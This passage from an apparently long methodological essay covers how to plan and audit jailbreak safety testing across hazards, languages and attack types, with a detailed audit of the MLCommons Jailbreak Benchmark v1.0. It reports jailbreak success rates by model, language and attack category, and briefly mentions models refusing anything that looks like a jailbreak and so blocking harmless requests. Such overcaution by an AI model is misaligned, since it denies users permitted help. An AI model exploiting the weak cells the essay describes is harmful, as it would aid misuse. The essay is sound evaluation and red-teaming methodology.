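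There is no formula for the proportions. A developer preparing to launch in one new country might put most of the money into the first row, while a team that plans to publish estimates for the whole grid needs to test more randomly chosen cells.

Testers should start with the cells they marked as high priority when declaring the grid, even if the estimates for those cells look reassuring. An error there would do serious harm or affect many people, so an estimate is a poor substitute for a test.

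In its July 2026 brief on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and advanced cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends choosing test languages by risk. According to the brief, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Besides the number of speakers, testers should consider whether the list includes different language families and scripts, which languages have little training data, where hostile groups are active, and where attackers are likely to exploit weak coverage.

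The brief suggests three tiers: full evaluation for the highest-priority languages, basic evaluation for others, and a minimum level of safety testing for languages with few resources. Adversarial testing should cover more languages than ordinary testing, which supports keeping rarely used languages in the grid. But the brief doesn't specify how many languages belong in each tier or how to weigh a large population against a known threat. Testers still have to make those choices and publish their reasons.

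The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing combinations of language, cultural context and the attacker's fluency or expertise, as well as prompts that mix languages. Ten languages make 45 possible pairs, so adding every two-language mixture would raise the language dimension from 10 values to 55, and the grid from 2,400 cells to 13,200. The brief also advises testing the model and the finished product separately, which would double the number of cells. Testers are unlikely to fill such a grid, so they need a systematic way to leave most of it out.

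### Covering arrays

Software testers have long had a similar problem, since a program may have dozens of settings and far too many combinations to try. Most bugs, however, appear when one or two settings have particular values. Testers can therefore use a pairwise covering array, a list of tests in which every pair of values from different settings occurs together at least once.

The results of Atil and colleagues can show how this works. Take three models, three languages and three attack types, which make 27 cells. Nine cells are enough to cover every pair:

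| | Plain | Logical expression | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-4o: 4% | Sonnet 4: 6% | Llama 70B: 47.5% |
| Turkish | Sonnet 4: 5% | Llama 70B: 59.5% | GPT-4o: 5% |
| Bengali | Llama 70B: 38% | GPT-4o: 63% | Sonnet 4: 13% |

Each language is paired with each attack type once. Each model appears once in every row and once in every column, so it is tested in every language and with every attack type. With a third of the tests, the averages are fairly close to those from the full grid. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and Llama 70B average 24%, 8% and 48% over their three cells, compared with 33%, 11% and 53% over all nine, and the order of the models is the same.

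But the array misses the worst cells. It tests Bengali with the adversarial prompt only on Sonnet 4, so it misses GPT-4o's 82%. It also misses Llama 70B's 92% and Sonnet 4's 44%, both in Turkish. These results depend on the combination of model, language and attack, while a pairwise array guarantees only that every combination of values from any two dimensions appears at least once. Only one in three arrangements of the same table would have included the 82%.

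A tester can avoid this miss by building a separate array for each model, with hazard, language and attack type as the dimensions. Each model is then tested on every combination of language and attack type with at least one hazard. Each array needs at least as many cells as the product of its two largest dimensions, here 20 × 12 = 240. These 240 cells are enough if the tester goes through the table of attack types and hazards and assigns the ten languages in rotation, starting one language later in each new row.

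The other 2,160 cells stay empty, and a weakness limited to one hazard, in one language, under one attack could be in any of them. Covering all three-way combinations would mean filling the whole grid. The method also suits software better because a bug usually appears every time the settings that trigger it are used, so one run per combination is enough. A model may give an unsafe response only one time in twenty, so each cell of the array still needs a reasonable number of prompts.

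### Random cells as a check

Helm and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and the BenchPress researchers hid some of the filled cells and predicted them. This shows how well an estimation method works for the kinds of cells people chose to test. To find out how well it works for the others, a tester has to pick some of them at random and run the tests. The tester should save the predictions first, because it is tempting to adjust the method after seeing the results.

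In the constructed budget, 360 cells are filled before the random draw, assuming that the priority cells and the array don't overlap. Suppose their mean attack success rate is 12%. With no information about the other 2,040 cells, the mean for the whole grid could be anything from 1.8% to 86.8%. Suppose the 40 random cells then average 15%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is 20 ÷ √40 = 3.2 points, so the mean of those 2,040 cells is probably between 9% and 21%. This narrows the range for the whole grid to roughly 9% to 20%, using only the random draw and no method for estimating untested cells.

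The same 40 cells can be used to check the predictions. A tester shouldn't expect an exact match, because with fifty prompts and a true rate of 10%, chance alone typically moves a cell's measured rate by about four percentage points. But if cells with predicted rates of around 10% repeatedly have measured rates of 30%, the estimates are not fit to publish.

A random check is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. Even if all 40 predictions were close, the bound for clean results would allow predictions to be badly wrong for about 7% of the untested cells, or nearly 150. If only ten of the 2,040 cells had an interaction as large as the Bengali one, the random draw would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

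### Adaptive search

A search that uses early results to choose which cells to test next is better at finding those few cells. For example, the tester could send five prompts to each of 200 untested cells, then 20 more to each of the 50 cells with the most unsafe responses, and finally 100 more to each of the ten worst. That takes 3,000 responses and leaves 1,000 of the search budget for checking what the search finds.

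Poor estimates can still be useful in such a search. A tester who knew only GPT-4o's English results and its rates for plain requests could have added the effects to predict its rates under the adversarial-prompt attack in the nine other languages. Bengali would have had the highest prediction, at 27%. That was far too low, but the tester would still have tried the right cell first. This was partly luck, because Bengali's lead over Turkish came from four responses, and Turkish turned out to be the safest language.

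The search can also drop a weak cell too early. A cell with a true unsafe-response rate of 30% has a 17% chance of showing no unsafe responses in the first five. To guard against this, the tester can reserve some later prompts for cells that looked clean or have very uncertain estimates.

Results from a search should stay out of the grid's ordinary averages, because most of the search's tests go to cells that looked bad. Even within one cell, the measured failure rate tends to be too high, because some cells are selected for a second round after failing unusually often by chance in the first. Retesting the worst cells with fresh prompts gives a fairer estimate, and only the fresh results should count towards each cell's rate.

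Some automated red-teaming tools also search within each cell. They keep changing a prompt until it works, and store the most successful prompt for each combination of, say, hazard and attack type. An empty cell in such a grid means that the search found no successful prompt there, whether it made a thousand attempts or none. A filled cell shows that at least one prompt worked, but not how often such prompts work.

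The fill rate then means almost the opposite. A fuller grid suggests a less safe model, although it could also come from a longer search. A tester who copies such results into an ordinary grid should record the number of attempts for every cell and mark cells with no attempts "not run". "No success in 400 attempts" is useful evidence about that search method, but the usual bound for clean results doesn't apply, because the attempts weren't independent prompts from a fixed set.

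### Keeping estimates marked

Even after this testing, roughly 2,000 of the 2,400 cells would have too few responses for a usable rate of their own. If the tester publishes estimates for these cells, each estimate needs its "estimated" mark, a range, and the name and date of the method. The simplest way to keep estimates from losing their marks is to store them in a separate column from test results, so that a query for attack success rates can't include them by accident. An average that combines estimates and test results should also be marked, with the share of its weight that comes from estimates.

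Estimates also shouldn't be used to fit the next version of the method. That would count earlier guesses as observations and make new estimates look more certain without any new evidence. When someone tests an estimated cell, the result should replace the estimate in the grid, but the old estimate is worth keeping in a log. After a few releases, comparing the log with the test results would show how far off the estimates usually were, and for which languages and attacks.

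If readers accepted estimates in place of test results, developers would have a reason to skip tests they expected to go badly. A developer who suspected that a model did badly in Bengali under attack could leave that cell empty and let the method fill in 27%. So an estimate can help decide what to test next, but it can't support a claim that a particular combination is safe.

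## Auditing a published grid: the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

Buyers, regulators and journalists can't choose which cells to test, so they have to work out from published summaries alone how much of the grid a safety claim covers. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark is a good example to practise on because its documentation is unusually thorough. Maple and colleagues, who describe version 1.0 of October 2026, report that the models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain prompts and 18.65% of attacked ones.

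To audit this claim, the auditor first checks the declared scope, then examines the gaps and the reasons for them, the denominators, the headline result under other weights, the weakest cell and the judge's errors. Finally, the auditor rewrites the claim to match the evidence.

### Declared scope

The benchmark has 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. Each request goes to eight open-weight models unaltered, then again in versions altered by attacks. Every exchange is a single text message and a single response. The main measure is the resilience gap:

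resilience gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate for plain prompts

*Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure because a model can reliably refuse plain requests and still be easy to jailbreak. The gap for version 1.0 is 18.65 − 11.08 = 7.57 percentage points.

MLCommons chose the models by a fixed rule. It ranked the chat models available from one hosting company, Together AI, by downloads over the previous month and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes. Three of the eight have up to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and five are larger.

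The attacks come from a taxonomy in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), which MLCommons published in February as version 0.7. The taxonomy sorts attacks by how they manipulate a prompt, with eight categories divided into 17 mechanisms. Each attack belongs to exactly one mechanism, so totals by attack type don't count anything twice. Version 1.0 has 12 attacks, with at least one in each category, so it can cover at most 12 of the 17 mechanisms.

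Maple and colleagues don't state the language of the prompts, and their list of exclusions doesn't mention language. The original requests were almost certainly in English. They come from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts, about half the 24,000 or so that MLCommons' main safety benchmark has per language across its public and private sets. The version 0.7 paper also describes the earlier benchmarks as starting from English prompts, and puts multilingual attacks out of scope.

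The language of the altered prompts is less certain. The MLCommons FAQ for version 0.5 calls the release "English-only" but lists "cross-language attacks" among its attack types. MLCommons keeps the version 1.0 attacks secret, so readers can't rule out that one of them involves translation. An auditor should write "English requests (inferred), language of attacks unknown".

### The gaps and their reasons

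With the codes for empty cells from earlier, the main gaps are:

| Gap | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized advice, a twelfth hazard | out of scope | The safety standard asks only for a disclaimer, which an attacker would ignore anyway |
| Content framing and deception, an attack category | unusable | The judge had a limitation that MLCommons found during validation |
| Two of the ten selected models | not run | Together AI changed its offering before testing was complete |
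| At least five of the 17 attack mechanisms | out of scope | MLCommons aimed for one mechanism per category in this release |
| Closed models | out of scope | Developers' terms may prohibit such tests, and MLCommons wanted to control who kept the prompts |
| Long conversations, images and tool-using systems | out of scope | They need different test methods |
| Each model's results by hazard or attack category | withheld | Risk of misuse, small samples and judge error |

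Most of these reasons are sensible, and MLCommons deserves credit for making it possible for an outsider to fill in the table. In version 0.5, the team started from a list of 100 open models and skipped any that failed to run, so readers know that 39 models completed the tests but not which ones dropped out. For version 1.0, readers know how many models were lost and why. The explanation for the content framing attack is the weakest, because Maple and colleagues don't describe the judge's limitation.

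The fill rate depends on which of these gaps the auditor counts. If plain prompts count as one attack type, each model has 11 × 13 = 143 cells. MLCommons has usable results for 12 of the 13 attack types on eight models, which fills 1,056 cells.

| Declared grid | Cells | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight completed models | 1,144 | 92% |
| Ten selected models | 1,430 | 74% |
| Ten models in English and French | 2,860 | 37% |

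The second row is the fairest for this release, because MLCommons had selected all ten models before it lost two. The third row assumes all the results are in English and adds French, the other language in which MLCommons has published results from its main safety benchmark.

All these figures describe the data MLCommons holds. It publishes results by model, by hazard and by attack category, each pooled over the other two dimensions, but no two-way tables. Since withheld cells count as empty, the fill rate of the public grid is zero.

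### Recovering the denominators

Maple and colleagues publish percentages by hazard but no counts. Each hazard has 24 requests and eight models, so there should be 192 responses to plain prompts. Every plain-prompt rate in their table does match a whole number out of 192:

| Hazard | Plain prompts | Recovered count | Under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 3 | 16.67% | 15.11 |
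| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 7 | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 10 | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 14 | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 17 | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 22 | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 27 | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 27 | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 34 | 21.79% | 4.08 |
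| Privacy | 17.71% | 34 | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 39 | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All | 11.08% | 234 of 2,112 | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The counts add up to 234 out of 2,112, which gives the published 11.08%. This implies that the plain-prompt part of the grid has no missing responses.

The judge called only three responses to plain violent-crime prompts unsafe, so at most three models gave any, and at least five gave none in 24. For a model with none in 24, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate is 12%, so the overall rate of 1.56% doesn't show that any single model is nearly perfect on violent crime.

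With 11 analysed attacks, each hazard should have 24 × 8 × 11 = 2,112 responses under attack. Some of the rates fit this denominator, but no whole number out of 2,112 gives the 22.66% for intellectual property, while 478 out of 2,109 does. A few responses are probably missing or have no valid label, but too few to affect the results. A match here is weaker evidence than for plain prompts, because many percentages fit a denominator this large by chance.

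The number of responses also makes the sample look larger than it is. The roughly 2,112 attacked responses for a hazard all come from the same 24 requests, so an unusual choice of requests would affect all of them.

MLCommons chose these requests by first sending the practice prompts to 12 models and keeping those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. It ranked the remaining prompts by how many models responded safely, took the top 75 for each hazard, and had two reviewers pick 24 that were clear and easy to transform. Every violent-crime request therefore had an unsafe rate of at least 2 in 12, or 17%, during screening, but in the benchmark the rate was 1.56%. The benchmark models may be safer than the ones used for screening. Some of the screening results may also have been due to chance or judge error, which would make a prompt look more dangerous than it is. Either way, the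 rates describe these 264 requests and not violent-crime or privacy requests in general.

### The headline under other weights

Each hazard has the same number of requests, so the pooled rate and the mean of the hazard rates are practically the same. The choice of models matters much more. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which is enough to work out the average for the five larger ones:

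(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) ÷ 5 ≈ −0.5

On average, then, the attacks made the larger models look very slightly safer. The 7.57 doesn't describe either group well, and it depends on one group having five models and the other three. MLCommons had aimed for five of each, so the two missing models were probably small. If each size class counted equally, the gap would be about 10 points.

Gemma 4 31B is grouped with the larger models, but the stated rule puts models with up to 31 billion parameters in the smaller class, and this one may be only slightly over the limit. Its gap was negative, so moving it to the smaller class would lower that class's average gap from about 21 points to below 16. Maple and colleagues rightly call the difference between the classes preliminary.

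The overall result also depends on the mix of attacks. Goel and colleagues observed in version 0.5 that attacks with little effect dampen the result, because every attack has equal weight. If MLCommons added 11 attacks that didn't work at all, the gap would fall by half without any model becoming safer.

The excluded content framing attack could move the average in either direction. If it had as many prompts as each of the others, and its success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall rate under attack would be between

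(11 × 18.65% + 0%) ÷ 12 = 17.1% and (11 × 18.65% + 100%) ÷ 12 = 25.4%

This puts the gap between 6.0 and 14.3 points. The upper half of the range is unlikely, but the missing attack may well be stronger than average. Maple and colleagues found that attacks that make a request look legitimate tended to do better than those that only disguise its wording. If content framing matched the best category, role-play and templates, at 35.7%, the overall rate would be 20.1% and the gap 9.0 points.

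Another possible distortion comes from Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the smaller models. MLCommons discovered after the tests that it had also used this model to write the prompts for one attack. Suppose the model's unsafe rate under all 11 attacks is R. Without the affected attack, whose rate is x, the average of the other ten would be

(11R − x) ÷ 10, which is lower than R by (x − R) ÷ 10

Since x can't be more than 1, the reduction is at most (1 − R) ÷ 10, as Maple and colleagues report. That is less than ten points for this model and less than 1.3 points for the average of all eight. But MLCommons also used Qwen 2.5 7B as one of three models to choose each attack's most successful settings, and the bound doesn't include any advantage the attacks gained from that.

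### The weakest cell

Without a two-way table, an auditor can't tell which model is weakest or on which hazard, but can still show that the weakest cell is fairly weak. The role-play and template category had an average unsafe response rate of 35.7% over all models and hazards. At least one cell must be as high as the average, which with 24 prompts per cell means at least nine unsafe responses, and possibly all 24. Structured wrappers averaged 32.8%, so at least one of their cells must have eight or more. Subject to the judge's errors, the benchmark is therefore good evidence against a claim that all these models resist every known attack.

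The resilience gap can hide weak cells even for a single model, because it subtracts one average from another. If an attack makes a model comply with 20 requests that it used to refuse, and refuse 20 others that it used to answer, the gap is zero, although the attack worked 20 times. For this reason, Goel and colleagues proposed counting changes in each direction. Version 1.0 doesn't report these counts, which would be especially useful for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, the three models with negative gaps.

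Maple and colleagues don't present those negative gaps as proof of robustness. A model may have failed to parse an altered prompt, the judge may have failed to parse a disguised response, or the model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Refusing this way would lower the unsafe rate but might also block harmless requests with unusual formatting. Some gaps are also small. GPT-OSS 120B's 3.3-point gap equals about nine of its 264 plain responses.

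### The judge's errors

Maple and colleagues checked the judge on 859 responses that people had labelled. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, the judge would have flagged 37.9% of responses even if all eight models had always responded safely. It actually flagged only 18.65% under attack, 11.08% for plain prompts and 1.56% for plain prompts about violent crime.

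The judge's error rate must therefore vary across the data. The 859 labelled responses came from only 15 requests, sent to 12 models with ten attacks, and MLCommons had chosen those requests because they suited attacks. The responses were probably harder to judge than most in the benchmark. The same mismatch appears in version 0.5, whose judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses in calibration but flagged only 20.1% of all plain responses in the benchmark.

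MLCommons added two of the 12 attacks too late for the labelled set. Since the analysis leaves out only one attack, the published results include at least one on which nobody measured the judge's accuracy. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and mostly agreed on the final verdict, with a reliability score of 0.88, but only one person labelled each of the other 819.

If false alarms are more common under attack, part of the resilience gap isn't real. Suppose the true unsafe rate were 5% both with and without attacks, and the judge caught 83.6% of unsafe responses in each case. A false-alarm rate that rose from 7% for plain prompts to 15% under attack would produce the entire gap of 7.57 points. This is an extreme example, and there are good reasons to think jailbreaks work. But Maple and colleagues say that attacked responses are harder to judge, and 15% is far below the rate they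 measured. If the judge instead misses more of the disguised responses, the true gap is larger than the published one.

MLCommons also gives each model a grade from Poor to Excellent. Every grade except the top one depends on the model's unsafe rate divided by that of a reference model. Dividing should remove some of the error that all models share, but false alarms don't cancel out. In a constructed example, a model has a true unsafe rate of 10% and the reference has 2%, so the ratio is 5 and the grade is Poor. If the judge catches 83.6% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates are 17.4% and 11.5%. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the grade rises to Fair. The reference is the second-best smaller model on plain prompts, here the middle one of three, so it can also change if a model is missing.

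In February, the version 0.7 paper made reporting judge accuracy for each family of attacks a condition for the next release, because an overall figure can hide blind spots. MLCommons (2026) repeated this advice when it announced the paper, but version 1.0 reports only overall error rates. The most useful improvement would be to have people label a random sample of the benchmark's own responses, flagged and unflagged, that includes plain prompts and every attack category.

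### The fall from version 0.5

The resilience gap was 19.81 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as direct evidence that models became harder to jailbreak. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions.

The results for plain prompts show how much the measurement changed. Models gave unsafe responses to 24.8% of the plain prompts about violent crime in version 0.5, which used 1,200 prompts, and to 1.56% in version 1.0. The mix of models also changed. The smaller models' average of about 21 points in the new release is close to the old figure for all 39 models, so the larger models account for most of the fall. To measure progress, MLCommons would have to run some of the same models, requests and attacks in both releases and score all the responses with one judge.

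### What the results support

An accurate version of the headline would be:

Eight open-weight models received 264 harmful requests, probably in English, as single text messages. A judge model labelled 11.08% of the responses unsafe. After 11 undisclosed attacks altered the same requests, the judge labelled 18.65% of the responses unsafe. The average increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models and close to zero for the five larger ones. The judge's error rate on these responses is unknown.

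The result is still useful because it suggests that refusing plain requests is a poor guide to how the smaller models handle attacks, and that role-play and wrappers deserve more attention than simple changes of wording. It doesn't support claims about closed models, long conversations or requests in French. Other tests cover some of those gaps. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks. But it measures what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker, so its results can't fill the empty cells in the MLCommons grid.

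MLCommons has serious reasons for keeping its detailed results private. A list of working attacks would help people misuse open-weight models, which nobody can fix centrally once people have downloaded them. Developers could also train against known prompts and raise their scores without making their models safer. For weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled over all models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations fighting such abuse, and MLCommons plans to release them once it can give margins of error. Meanwhile, authorised auditors can see the full records.

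People could calculate a margin of error for the judge's labels by checking a random sample for mistakes. This weakens one argument for waiting, which is that the judge returns only "violating" or "non-violating", with no measure of confidence. Like Anthropic, MLCommons could also publish the number of prompts and usable labels in each cell without the rates.

### A reporting form

Most of the answers an auditor needs are in the benchmark's documentation, but they are scattered over many pages, and the auditor has to calculate a few from percentages. A one-page form would save readers this work. It would also expose several of the common faults listed in *Position (2025)*, a critique of safety evaluations, including English-only prompts, inconsistent subsampling and a lack of manual checks.

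Testers should complete the form for each headline claim and write "unknown" or "withheld" instead of leaving a space blank. If the attacks are secret, category names are enough.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Exact wording: ___ Date of tests: ___ |
| Models | Names and versions: ___ Selected: ___ Completed: ___ |
| Dimensions | Hazards: ___ Languages: ___ Attack types, including none: ___ |
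| Type of test | Single messages, conversations, images or tools: ___ |
| Declared grid | Date fixed: ___ Later changes: ___ |
| Fill rate | ___ of ___ cells. High-priority cells: ___ of ___ |
| Thinnest coverage | Language, hazard or attack type: ___ Filled: ___ of ___ cells |
| Empty cells | Not run: ___ Unusable: ___ Withheld: ___ Of these, estimated: ___ |
| Excluded cells | Impossible: ___ Out of scope: ___ Reasons: ___ |
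| Prompts | Source and selection rule: ___ Different requests per cell: ___ |
| Attempts | Per prompt: ___ Rule for combining them: ___ |
| Headline | ___ unsafe of ___ labelled responses. Weights: ___ |
| Other averages | Pooled: ___ Mean of cell rates: ___ Range if empty cells are 0% to 100%: ___ |
| Effect of attacks | Safe to unsafe: ___ Unsafe to safe: ___ |
| Worst tested cell | Combination: ___ Result: ___ of ___ Retested with fresh prompts: ___ |
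| Judge | Unsafe responses missed: ___ of ___ Safe responses flagged: ___ of ___ |
| Judge check | Random sample of these results: ___ Least accurate language or attack type: ___ |
| Overlaps | Tested models that also helped to write attacks, choose settings or judge: ___ |
| Private evidence | What is withheld and why: ___ Who can inspect it: ___ |
| Restated claim | Limited to the filled cells: ___ |
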